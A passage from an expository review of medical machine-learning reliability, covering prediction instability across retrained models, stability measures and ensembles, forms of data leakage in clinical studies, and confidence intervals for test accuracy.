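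Larger networks disagreed less on datasets where they were also more accurate. Lockfisch and colleagues compared two versions of EfficientNet, with 5.3 million and 19.5 million weights. On the retinal scans and breast images, the larger version was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On the other three datasets, accuracy and agreement both changed by less than a point. Of the 156 breast test images, 34 became stable with the larger network, but 14 became unstable.

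### Whether the networks were equally good

Lockfisch and colleagues call their networks "equally valid" because the networks' error rates were statistically indistinguishable. They treated two networks as indistinguishable if the confidence intervals for their error rates overlapped. All but two of the networks in the main experiment were indistinguishable from the best one in their group.

But two models can differ in accuracy even when a comparison detects no difference, especially on a small test set. The best EfficientNetB2 network made 11 errors on the 156 breast images. Another network would have counted as worse only if it had made at least 28, so accuracies of 93% and 83% counted as equal. Comparing intervals this way is also a weak test, as Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.

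To show that two networks are equally accurate, researchers need to choose the largest difference they would accept and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. The breast test set is too small for this. Random pairs of EfficientNetB2 networks disagreed on 11% of the images. If two networks disagree that often but have the same score, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their true accuracy extends about 5 percentage points either side of zero. Narrowing it to 2 points either side would take about 1,000 images.

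Lockfisch and colleagues also ran McNemar's test, which uses only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two are equally accurate, each should be right on about half of these. On the 8,825 abdominal CT test images, the test distinguished the best ConvNeXt network from all but 6 of the other 49. That comparison exaggerates the differences, since the best of 50 scores is partly luck. When they instead compared the networks with the one they had used to choose the learning rate, the test could not distinguish 33 of the 49 from it.

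Some of the disagreement therefore arose because some networks were worse than others. A hospital would still have had trouble avoiding the worse networks, because tuning-set scores predicted test-set scores poorly.

### Interval width and flip rate

A yes-or-no answer does not show how much the predicted risk behind it changes from one model to another. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) proposes two measures, one for the risk and one for the decision. Both use the patient's predicted risks from B retrainings of the same model.

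The empirical prediction interval width is the range that contains the middle 95% of those risks:

ePIW = Q(0.975) − Q(0.025)

Q(0.975) is the value that 97.5% of the patient's predicted risks fall below, and Q(0.025) is the value that 2.5% fall below. A width of 0.3 means that the predicted risk varied by 30 percentage points after discarding the highest and lowest 2.5% of runs.

The empirical decision flip rate is the share of pairs of retrained models that put the patient on opposite sides of the decision threshold, the risk above which a doctor would act:

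eDFR = (number of pairs that disagree) / [B(B − 1)/2]

Suppose five retrainings give a heart-attack patient risks of death of 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.12, and the threshold is 0.07. Two risks are below the threshold and three are above it, so 2 × 3 = 6 of the 10 pairs of models disagree and the flip rate is 0.6. With many retrainings, the rate cannot go much above 0.5, which corresponds to an even split. When there are two possible answers, the flip rate is 1 minus the PPA of Lockfisch and colleagues.

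The two measures can differ widely. A patient whose predicted risk ranges from 0.30 to 0.70 has a wide interval but a flip rate of zero at a threshold of 0.07.

Miller and Blume first used simulated patients, whose true risks they knew. They trained each model 100 times on new samples of patients and 100 times on one fixed sample with new seeds, then tested every model on the same 10,000 patients. For patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, just below the threshold of about 0.53, the average interval widths were:

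| Model | New samples of 500 | New samples of 5,000 | New seeds, 500 patients | New seeds, 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic fitting | 0.260 | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, stochastic gradient descent | 0.240 | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.105 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.069 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.491 | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.093 |

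When trained on new samples of 500 patients, the larger network gave predictions for the same person that spanned 49 percentage points, almost twice the span for logistic regression. The flip rates were closer, at 0.40 for the network and 0.30 for logistic regression. Both models had similar average accuracy, about 73% with 500 training patients and 74% with 5,000. However, the simulated outcomes came from a logistic regression model, so a neural network's flexibility offered little advantage.

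In Miller and Blume's study, new seeds gave the larger neural network a width of 0.137 with 500 patients, while new training samples gave 0.491. These figures do not support their description of the two effects on the neural networks as comparable. With 5,000 patients, the widths were closer (0.093 and 0.154), because the extra data reduced the variation between samples much more than the variation between seeds.

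The logistic regression results suggest that the fitting method matters as well as the type of model. With 5,000 patients and stochastic gradient descent, logistic regression's predictions varied more between seeds than those of either neural network. This kind of logistic regression has only one best solution, so the predictions presumably varied because training stopped before reaching it. A deterministic method, which reaches the same solution every time, eliminated the variation.

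Miller and Blume also predicted death within 30 days for patients in GUSTO-I, a trial of heart-attack treatments from the early 1990s. About 7% of the patients died. Neural networks again gave more variable predictions than logistic regression, with training sets of both 500 and 5,000 patients. The predictions varied most for patients with high predicted risks, far above the threshold of 0.07, so much of this variation would not have changed a decision. Miller and Blume judged the models to be similar on accuracy and on log loss, a measure that penalises confident wrong predictions. The accuracy figures are weak evidence that the models perform similarly, because so few patients died.

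### Checking stability with the bootstrap

Developers usually have one dataset and cannot draw new samples from the population. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend imitating new samples with the bootstrap:

1. Develop the model on all N patients and record each patient's predicted risk.
2. Draw N patients at random from the same dataset, returning each one before drawing the next. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
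3. Repeat the whole development process on this sample, including tuning and the choice of predictors, and use the resulting model to predict the risk of every original patient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are at least 200 bootstrap models, and compare their predictions with the originals.

For each patient, Riley and Collins average the absolute differences between the bootstrap predictions and the original prediction. They also calculate a classification instability index, the share of bootstrap models that put the patient on the other side of the decision threshold from the original model.

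Riley and Collins distinguish four levels of stability: the average predicted risk, the whole distribution of risks, the risks of subgroups, and the risk of each individual. A model can be fairly stable at one level and very unstable at the next. In their simulation, the true average risk was 0.5, and they developed 1,000 models on separate samples of 100 patients. The average predicted risk was between 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of the models. For a low-risk subgroup, the average was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. One patient with a true risk of about 0.5 received predictions from 0.14 to 0.85. With 385 patients, the minimum sample size they recommend for this case, the average and the distribution of risks were stable, but individual predictions still varied considerably.

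*Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to logistic regression on GUSTO-I. When models were developed from all 40,830 patients, bootstrap predictions for someone with an original predicted risk of 0.2 ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25. With 500 patients, they ranged from about 0 to 0.8. The AUC reflected little of this instability, as 95% of the bootstrap models from the smaller sample scored between 0.77 and 0.82. Some patients with an original risk of 0.2 had a 15–20% chance of falling below a threshold of 0.1 in another model.

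Developers' choices also affect stability. Riley and Collins built a random forest on 752 GUSTO-I patients using the software's default settings. Its bootstrap predictions differed from the original predictions by 0.047 on average. Limiting the depth of the trees reduced the average difference to 0.019, the same as for a penalised logistic regression. When they set aside 300 patients to correct the forest's calibration, the difference rose to 0.045, mainly because fewer patients were left to build the forest.

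The bootstrap only measures variation within the population that supplied the data, so a stable model may still fail at another hospital. It also requires a lot of computation for deep learning, because each bootstrap model needs a full training run, and Lockfisch and colleagues consider it largely infeasible for modern networks. Retraining a few times with new seeds takes less computation but misses the effect of sampling different patients, which was the larger source of variation in Miller and Blume's simulation.

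### Changing the method

A patient's predicted risk can depend on the type of model a team chooses. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared five methods on 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. The AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84. Three of the models had an AUC of 0.84, but for one patient, logistic regression gave a risk of 1.1%, a neural network 1.2%, and a penalised logistic regression 2.8%. Of these three, only the last was above the decision threshold of 2%, which is low because missing a clot can be fatal. For the same patient, a random forest gave a risk of 0 and a support vector machine gave 10%.

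These models differed in calibration. The random forest and the support vector machine were clearly miscalibrated. The neural network was well calibrated overall, but about 5% of the patients it placed below the 2% threshold had a clot. Checking calibration near the threshold would have given developers a reason to prefer one model over another, which the AUC did not.

The number of models in a comparison strongly affects how much multiplicity researchers find. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), 5.7% of patient subgroups showed a gap between a random forest and logistic regression. With five models, 42.4% showed a gap between at least one pair, although not all five met the study's standard for similar performance. Rankings of subgroups from most to least affected had a correlation of only 0.03 between two parts of the data,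 so a hospital could not rely on such a ranking to decide which groups need extra checks.

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel (2026) suggests that developers report how much similarly accurate models disagree about each person. Frohnapfel argues that this could help developers comply with the accuracy provisions of the European Union's AI Act.

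### More data and simpler models

More training data reduces the variation. In the GUSTO-I example of Riley, Pate and colleagues, the average difference between bootstrap and original predictions fell from 0.023 with 500 patients to 0.0028 with all 40,830. Few hospitals have that many patients with the same condition.

A simpler model is worth trying when it performs as well. Miller and Blume recommend choosing the more stable model when accuracy is comparable, but it is not always comparable. In a study by Lopez-Martinez and colleagues, the neural network had a higher AUC than logistic regression on all four tasks, by 0.006 for emergency admissions in general and by 0.065 for diabetes. For diabetes, however, logistic regression had a higher area under the precision-recall curve, which is better suited to rare outcomes.

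The finding that larger networks can be more stable does not contradict this advice. Lockfisch and colleagues saw a clear benefit only where the larger network was more accurate, while Miller and Blume studied a problem where extra flexibility did not help. Logistic regression is also a realistic alternative for a table of ages and blood tests, but much less so for the raw pixels of a scan.

### Averaging and bagging

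A hospital can also install several trained models, called an ensemble, and average their predictions. If the models vary independently, this divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of models, as with scores averaged over seeds. When Zech and colleagues averaged groups of ten networks, the standard deviation of an X-ray's predicted probability fell from 54% of its mean to 17%, close to the expected 54 / √10. In Lopez-Martinez and colleagues' study, averaging raised the rank correlation between runs for emergency admissions from 0.931 to 0.980, higher than for logistic regression.

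In bagging, developers train each model on a different random sample of the training patients and then average the results. Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, proved how many models are enough to make the choice of seed unimportant. They call a procedure (ε, δ)-stable if two seeds give a patient predictions that differ by ε or more with probability at most δ. A bagged model meets this condition for k patients if the number of models, V, is at least

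V = [ln(2k/δ) / ε²] × (4v² + 2ε/3)

Here v² is the variance of a single model's prediction across samples and seeds, for the patient with the largest variance. Predictions lie between 0 and 1, so v² cannot exceed 1/4, and developers can calculate a sufficient number of models without knowing anything else about the model. For one patient, with ε and δ both 0.1, the formula gives 300 × 1.067, or about 320 models.

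Williams and Schuler tested this number on a simulated dataset of 100 people. In 75% of pairs of single networks with different seeds, the two predictions for a new person differed by more than 0.1. Pairs of bagged models with 320 networks each never differed by that much in 1,000 repetitions. The formula assumes the worst case, so fewer models are often enough, but a stricter target of ε = 0.02 raises the number to about 7,600.

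The guarantee applies to new seeds on the same training data. Another team with different patients could build an equally stable bagged model that gives different predictions. Riley, Pate and colleagues similarly point out that ensembles in general reduce instability, but the number of patients still limits them.

Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tried to get similar stability from a single network. They trained 200 networks on bootstrap samples, then a final one with a penalty for departing from the others' predictions. On GUSTO-I, the final network's predictions were on average 0.019 from the median of the 200, compared with 0.059 for an ordinary network. The AUC hardly changed. Bagging came even closer to the median, but Matijevic and Yau argue that a single network is easier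 to explain. In their bagged model for heart disease, blood pressure was the most important predictor in some networks and among the least important in others.

The comparison favours the method because the penalty trains the network to match the same predictions used to score it. A stronger test would repeat the whole procedure on new samples of patients and compare the final networks. The method also saves no training time, because developers still have to train the 200 networks.

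### Abstaining when models disagree

An average can hide disagreement among the models. Developers can instead set an ensemble to abstain when its models disagree and leave those cases to a clinician. Lockfisch and colleagues tested ensembles of two, five and ten networks that answered only when every member agreed. The ensembles' answers were correct more often than those of single networks, and two ensembles usually agreed with each other more often than two single networks did. On retinal scans with ResNet50, agreement rose from 94.6% for single networks to 96.2% for ensembles of ten. On breast ultrasound, it fell from 90.0% to 87.9%, apparently because the measure does not count it as agreement when one ensemble answers and the other abstains.

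Requiring every network to agree becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. Suppose that 90% of all the networks a developer could train would classify an image as benign. Two networks chosen at random will agree about it 82% of the time, but ten will all agree only 35% of the time. A clinician has to read the images on which the networks disagree, and these are likely to be the harder cases. If an ensemble abstains on 15% of 400 scans a day, a radiologist has to read 60 scans, each of which may take longer than an average scan.

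*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) separates the two ways such a system can fail. It can send a correct prediction to an expert, which wastes the expert's time, or let a wrong one through. The paper's rule is based on how decisively the ensemble favours one answer and how much each model's prediction changes when the input is altered slightly. Compared with checking a single model, ensembles let far fewer errors through and sent moderately more cases to experts. The experiments used language and tabular data rather than medical images, and Banerjee and colleagues assume that the expert is always right. But radiologists disagree about diagnoses as well as outlines. In a study cited by Zech and colleagues, radiologists disagreed with each other on 30% of abdominal and pelvic CT scans, and with their own earlier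 readings on 25%.

Abstaining when models disagree does not catch errors that all the models share. In the study by Lockfisch and colleagues, the networks gave the same wrong answer for some chest X-rays, even in the largest ensembles. Because the networks agreed, the system would not have sent those X-rays to a radiologist.

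## Leakage of test information into training

Leakage occurs when training or tuning draws on information that would not be available for a new patient. It makes a model look better in testing than it will be in a clinic. Averaging over seeds or models reduces random variation, but it cannot correct for leakage, which raises every score. If a model is right about 80% of new patients and leakage adds 10 percentage points to its test score, individual training runs might score 88% or 92%. The average of 100 runs will be very close to 90%, with an error margin too narrow to include the true 80%. Adding patients does not solve the problem if developers collect and divide the data in the same way.

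In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. They sorted leakage into eight types under three headings: researchers fail to separate the test data from the training data, the model uses predictors it should not have, or the test set does not represent the cases the claim is about. The third heading includes test cases related to training cases, such as a second scan of the same patient. Later audits of medical studies have found examples under all three headings.

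### The same patient on both sides of a split

If developers split images at random, slices from one patient can end up in both the training and test sets, and a network can score well by recognising the patient. According to *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026), Wen and colleagues reviewed neural networks for detecting Alzheimer's disease on MRI in 2020 and concluded that more than half of the papers might have had leakage. Yağış and colleagues later found that splitting brain slices at random inflated accuracy by 29% to 55% across four datasets of people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease.

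The effect is smaller for brain tumours. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, trained four networks to distinguish three types of tumour on 3,064 slices from 233 patients. They ran five-fold cross-validation twice, once with each patient's slices in a single fold and once with slices assigned at random, which put slices from 224 patients in more than one fold. Both runs had the same number of slices of each tumour type per fold. Random assignment raised balanced accuracy (the average share of each tumour type classified correctly) by 0.032 to 0.046. For ResNet50, it rose from 0.939 to 0.982. ResNet50 also appeared better calibrated, as the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank from 3.2 percentage points to 0.3.

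The higher accuracy persisted when Li and Oluwadare retrained two of the networks with new seeds and new splits. They also tested whether the networks recognised individual patients. They kept the test slices fixed and replaced some training slices with either other slices from the test patients or slices of the same tumour type from other patients. The test patients' own slices gave a statistically significant advantage in only one of the four main comparisons. Random splitting clearly raised the score, but the experiment could not separate the effect of patient identity from the effects of similar anatomy or scanner settings.

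Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, measured the effect on 10,661 images of single blood cells from 73 people, some of whom had leukaemia. Albzour used a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of features, without training it further, and gave the features to two simpler classifiers:

| Classifier | AUC, people kept together | AUC, cells divided at random |
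|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.880 | 0.920 |
| Support vector machine | 0.878 | 0.916 |

Albzour expects a larger gap for networks trained directly on images, because they can learn how each person's cells look, but did not test this. Even with each person's cells kept together, the score did not reliably predict performance on new patients. The two classifiers had AUCs of only 0.744 and 0.781 on cells from another 28 people. The drop to these AUCs is larger than the drop from removing the leakage, although 28 people are too few to measure it precisely.

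The inflation varies so much partly because accuracy on an easy task is already close to 100%. A network that correctly classifies 94% of tumours in new patients can gain at most 6 percentage points, while one that detects Alzheimer's disease with 66% accuracy can gain up to 34.

Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 studies. The 27 that clearly kept each person's data together when splitting it reported accuracies of 66% to 90%, and the six with a high risk of leakage reported 95% to 99%. The studies used different data and methods, so this gap does not measure the effect of leakage. However, one study compared both ways of splitting, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when each person's data was kept together. High-risk methods became less common, falling from two of the three studies from 2016–2019 to 9.5%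 of those from 2022–2023, though three studies are too few to give a reliable starting rate.

Splitting data by patient is less common in other specialities. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental X-ray studies, found that only 4 of 16 publications confirmed doing so. *MalariaNet* describes a popular set of 27,558 blood cell images from about 200 patient slides. Researchers usually split it by cell, although the slide identifier in every file name would let them split it by slide.

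### Scaling, feature selection and oversampling before the split

Developers often process the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. For example, they might rescale each blood test using the average and standard deviation of all the patients, which lets the test patients slightly influence the training data. The effect is usually small, because one patient hardly changes an average and the average contains no information about who fell ill. In *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026), calculating the scaling separately within each training fold raised the AUC from 0.852 to 0.857, so this leak had not inflated the score.

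Selecting features before the split does much more damage, because the selection uses the outcomes. Varoquaux and Cheplygina report that some studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder selected features from brain scans this way. An example with random labels shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a researcher has 5,000 unrelated measurements for each of 100 patients and labels 50 of the patients "ill" at random. Nothing can predict these labels, so the true accuracy of any model is 50%.

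The researcher first selects features from the whole dataset:

1. Calculate the correlation of each measurement with the labels across all 100 patients. By chance, the correlations vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1.
2. Keep the 20 strongest. Their average size is about 0.315.
3. Divide the patients into five folds. For each fold, build a model on the other 80 patients that adds up the 20 rescaled measurements, reversing those with a negative correlation, and predicts illness if the total is above average.

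The totals of the "ill" patients are on average 20 × 0.315 = 6.3 above the midpoint, and those of the others are 6.3 below it. Within each group, the totals have a standard deviation of √(20 × (1 − 0.315²)), or about 4.2. The expected accuracy is therefore

Φ(6.3 / 4.2) ≈ 0.93

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The model appears to be 93% accurate because the patients in each test fold helped to choose the measurements, so the chance correlations hold for them too.

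If the researcher instead divides the patients first and selects 20 measurements using only the 80 training patients, the correlations in the training data are even stronger, at about 0.35. But they do not hold for the other 20 patients, and the accuracy averages 50%. Reshuffling the folds after selecting from the whole dataset would give about 93% again. More patients reduce this kind of leakage because chance correlations shrink, but with 1,000 patients the model would still appear 67% accurate.

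Oversampling, or copying the records of patients with a rare outcome so that the network trains on more examples of it, can put the same patient in both the training and test sets. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the developers include each of them 19 times to balance the groups. If they then put a random fifth of the records in the test set, almost every sick patient in it will have an identical copy in the training set. Oversampling only the training set avoids this.

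### Predictors recorded after the outcome or because of it

Hospital records often contain information that was not available at the time of prediction. For example, hospitals finalise diagnostic billing codes (ICD codes) only after the hospital stay ends. If a patient arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, develops septic shock and dies several days later, a model that uses the final codes to predict death on the first day already has the septic shock diagnosis as an input.

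*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) predicted death in hospital from diagnostic codes alone. It used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, with 422,534 admissions. Three types of model had AUCs between 0.971 and 0.976, and the strongest predictors included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Some codes, however, record chronic diseases that doctors would have known about from the start. The paper has no comparison model built from diagnoses known on admission, so it is unclear how much of the AUC came from leakage.

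The MIMIC documentation warns against using an admission's codes to predict that admission's outcomes. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed frequently cited studies based on MIMIC and found that 37 of the 92 that predicted such outcomes had used the codes anyway.

A single number can also cause this kind of leakage. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) withdraws the results of an earlier version of the same model. That version was meant to predict death using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care, but an audit found that its inputs included the patient's total length of stay.

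The length of patient follow-up can also reveal the outcome. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* predicts which people with mild memory problems will develop Alzheimer's disease. Its uncorrected model had an AUC of 0.934. Limiting everyone's follow-up to four years reduced the AUC to 0.833, and removing visits after the diagnosis brought it to 0.852. The fully corrected model had an AUC of 0.859.

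Some timing errors have little effect. In *TWICE* (2026), a model of intensive-care patients, about 10% of clinical notes had timestamps earlier than their creation. Changing every note's timestamp to the time when staff filed it lowered the average AUC over 44 tasks only from 0.8444 to 0.8434. The model received only the type of each note, not its text, which probably limited the effect.

Images can also show the consequences of a diagnosis. Varoquaux and Cheplygina mention chest X-rays of collapsed lungs that show the drain doctors inserted as treatment. A network that has learned to detect drains would miss patients who have not yet been treated.

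Correct timestamps do not always prevent leakage. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that doctors discuss a patient's discharge in their notes before it happens, so a model can use the notes to "predict" a decision already made. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the example of predicting death just as staff disconnect a ventilator, when the family may already have agreed to end treatment.

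### Neighbouring segments of one recording

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers often cut a recording of several minutes into segments of a few seconds and treat each as a separate example. But the signal drifts as the participant tires or the electrodes shift, so neighbouring segments resemble each other whatever the participant is doing. If random cross-validation folds put some of these segments in the training set and others in the test set, a classifier can identify the recording instead of the mental state.

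White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, demonstrated this leakage with recordings of people watching film clips. When one-second segments were assigned to folds at random, a classifier distinguished negative from neutral clips with 90.9% accuracy. After they randomly swapped the labels of half the clips, which removed any real difference between the two groups, the accuracy was 92.1%.

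They also recorded 12 people listening to speech or resting, two states that are hard to tell apart. They measured true accuracy with five-second trials, each used as a single example. With 60-second trials, random folds overestimated this accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in 11 of 12 comparisons. Keeping each trial in one fold underestimated it by 6 to 11 points in eight of the 12, perhaps because this left only five independent trials of each state for training. When the states were easy to tell apart, random folds gave nearly the true accuracy.

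Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, compared four ways of dividing EEG recordings from 74 people doing memory tasks of different difficulty. Each person's data came in three blocks. The average accuracies were:

| Classifier | Train on first block, test on the rest | Leave one block out | Ten folds in time order | Ten shuffled folds |
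|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMDM, one broad frequency band | 59.4% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| RMDM, several narrow bands | 65.7% | 67.4% | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| Band power | 62.5% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| Spatial filters (FBCSP) | 65.9% | 69.8% | 81.8% | 85.2% |

FBCSP's accuracy rose by 19.3 points from the strictest test to the most lenient. (The abstract's "up to 30.4%" is the upper end of a confidence interval.) Shuffled folds also provide more training data, but this probably explains little of the rise, since going from one training block to two added only 3.9 points. FBCSP adapts more closely to its training data than the other methods, and it gained the most from the leakage. The choice of folds therefore affected which method looked best. When the two tasks were similar in difficulty, narrow-band RMDM was the most accurate in the strictest test, but FBCSP beat it in both ten-fold tests.

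Sometimes no split can remove the leakage. In one dataset, participants did all repetitions of a task back to back on each day. Schroeder and colleagues got accuracies about 10 points higher using only the first day than using all three, even when they kept blocks whole in the split. On a single day, the task and the time of the recording changed together, so a classifier could use either.

### Choosing the model on the test set

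Picking the best of many settings inflates the score on the tuning set, and using the test set to choose a model inflates the test score in the same way. If developers compare 100 models, all truly 80% accurate, on the same 100 test patients, and the models make independent errors, the best will score about 90%. With 1,000 patients, it will score about 83%. The increase is smaller for real models because they share many of their errors.

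Varoquaux and Cheplygina call a gradual form of leakage "overfitting by observer". A researcher checks the cross-validation score, adjusts the method and tries again, until the test folds have become part of the tuning data. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite an experiment in which such adjustments gave better-than-chance results on random data.

Competitions on the website Kaggle can expose the problem because teams see their scores on a public test set while they work, but the final ranking uses a private one. Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined eight medical imaging competitions. In one, on outlining collapsed lungs, scores fell from the public set to the private set by more than the gap between the winner and a model at the edge of the top 10%. They also cite an analysis of Kaggle results suggesting that the problem is smaller when test sets contain at least several thousand cases.

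Developers can also use test patients' data by accident. *TWICE* discloses that some checks during development used a random sample from the tuning and test patients combined. These checks used what happened to the test patients over the next 24 hours, but not the outcomes the model had to predict. Readers could not have discovered this otherwise.

### Duplicated images in merged datasets

Public datasets often combine older ones, so the same image can appear several times. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) examined three popular sets of brain tumour scans. In the largest, 28.8% of the test images had a near-identical copy in the training set. The largest set also contained 82.9% of the images in another of the three, so a team that trains on the first and uses the other for external validation is mostly testing the model on images it was trained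 on.

Vangala and colleagues trained nine networks on the largest dataset and scored them with and without the duplicated test images. Removing the duplicates raised balanced accuracy by 0.009 on average, so the duplicates did not appear to have improved the scores.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance*, found that training on near-duplicates of test images clearly raised scores on another merged dataset. They kept the test images the same and compared two training sets of equal size, with the same mix of tumour types and viewing angles. One excluded images that closely resembled a test image, and the other included some of them in place of other images. Over five seeds, the near-duplicates raised accuracy from 0.965 to 0.991 and the Dice score by 0.032.

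Huang and colleagues' design gives the better estimate. Vangala and colleagues compared scores on different test images, so the duplicated images may have been harder. They tried to check this with two models that had not trained on the data, but one scored higher on the duplicated images and the other scored lower. The remaining test images were not independent of the training set either. Of the 201 test images that Vangala and colleagues could trace to a patient, 192 had another slice from the same patient in the training set.

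### Test images in a foundation model's training data

Developers increasingly start from foundation models, which other organisations have trained on very large datasets. If those datasets include data from the test patients, carefully splitting the developer's own data cannot remove the leakage.

*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traced patient identifiers through datasets for models that answer questions about microscope slides of tumours. Most of the slides came from a single public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas. One training collection included 92.3% of the patients in one popular test, all of the patients in another, and 83.1% of the patients in its own test set.

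The overlap is easier to measure than its effect. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) reports that a model trained on that collection scores higher on test questions about patients in its training data than on the other test questions. However, the two groups of questions might also differ in difficulty, which could explain some of the gap.

Without patient identifiers, researchers have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a test. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, tried four methods on models that answer questions about medical images. One method uses the order of the questions, because a model trained on the original file may predict them better in their original order than in a random one. All five models showed this pattern for a public copy of the OmniMedVQA test, but an older, non-medical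 model did not, which suggests that the five had been trained on the file.

The other methods were less reliable. Two of them also flagged the older model, which was unlikely to have trained on the tests. The fourth searched 1.85 million figures from medical papers for test images. Xu and colleagues inspected the 20 closest matches by eye, and almost all were similar views of different patients.

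### Checks for each kind of leakage

| Leakage | What developers can do | What a reader can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Same patient on both sides | Split by patient identifier and check for overlap | A statement that the split was by patient |
| Processing before the split | Fit every step on the training data only | The order of the steps in the code |
| Late predictors | List when each value entered the record | Billing codes, treatments or length of stay among the predictors |
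| Neighbouring segments | Keep each block together and mix the conditions over time | How the folds relate to the recordings |
| Reuse of the test set | Log every test and confirm the result on new patients | The log, if the paper includes one |
| Duplicated images | Compare images across the split and check where each dataset came from | Merged datasets with a common source |
| Pretraining data | Test on data that was never public | The foundation model's list of training data |

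Developers can check for several kinds of leakage at once by shuffling the outcomes and repeating the whole process, including feature selection. Without leakage, the result should be close to chance. All the images of a patient, or all the segments of a trial, must receive the same shuffled label. When White and Power instead shuffled labels segment by segment, average accuracies were between 48% and 52%, which hid the leakage. Shuffling also cannot reveal late predictors, because it breaks their link with the outcome. To find these, Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored each value and asking clinicians what staff would have known by then. Nested cross-validation avoids choosing a model on the test folds by tuning the model separately within each training set.

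Software for finding duplicates needs testing too. A common method flagged 93% of the test images as duplicates in a chest X-ray dataset that had none, so Vangala and colleagues compared pixels instead. They also recommend training a simple model on file properties such as image dimensions and file size. On the largest brain tumour dataset, this model distinguished scans with tumours from those without at a balanced accuracy of 0.959, without using the images. A network could achieve a similar score by learning which source a scan came from.

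Readers cannot detect some leaks from a paper alone. They cannot tell how many models a team tested and discarded, and without the code they often cannot tell whether the team selected features before splitting the data. Sometimes the developers cannot check for leaks either. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses a public archive of 1,224 images from 230 patients that does not record which patient each image came from. Searching for similar images is a poor substitute for patient identifiers. Huang and colleagues' method found only 5.8% of the same-patient pairs in a dataset where the patients were known. Developers of foundation models do not usually publish their pretraining data, so Zhang and colleagues had to leave the pretraining of the image-reading networks out of their audit.

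## Uncertainty from a limited test set and claims that one model beats another

Even a test without leakage gives an uncertain score, because a different sample of patients would have given a different score. The uncertainty depends on how many patients are in the test set and how much the model's performance varies among them. Researchers can estimate it from a single test set without retraining the model. Few papers do so, although many claim improvements smaller than the likely error.

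### Intervals for an accuracy and for a mean Dice score

Suppose a model classifies 450 of 500 test images correctly, and each image comes from a different patient. If a correct answer counts as 1 and an error as 0, the accuracy is the average of 500 such scores, or 0.9. A single score has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, and averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one, is therefore

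√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 0.0134

About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends 1.96 × 0.0134, or 2.6 percentage points, on either side of 90%. Halving this margin would take four times as many images.

The formula, known as the Wald interval, is unreliable when the measured accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model classifies 20 out of 20 images correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating a standard error from each possible true accuracy instead of the measured one. It includes a possible accuracy if the measured accuracy is within 1.96 standard errors of it. For 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%.

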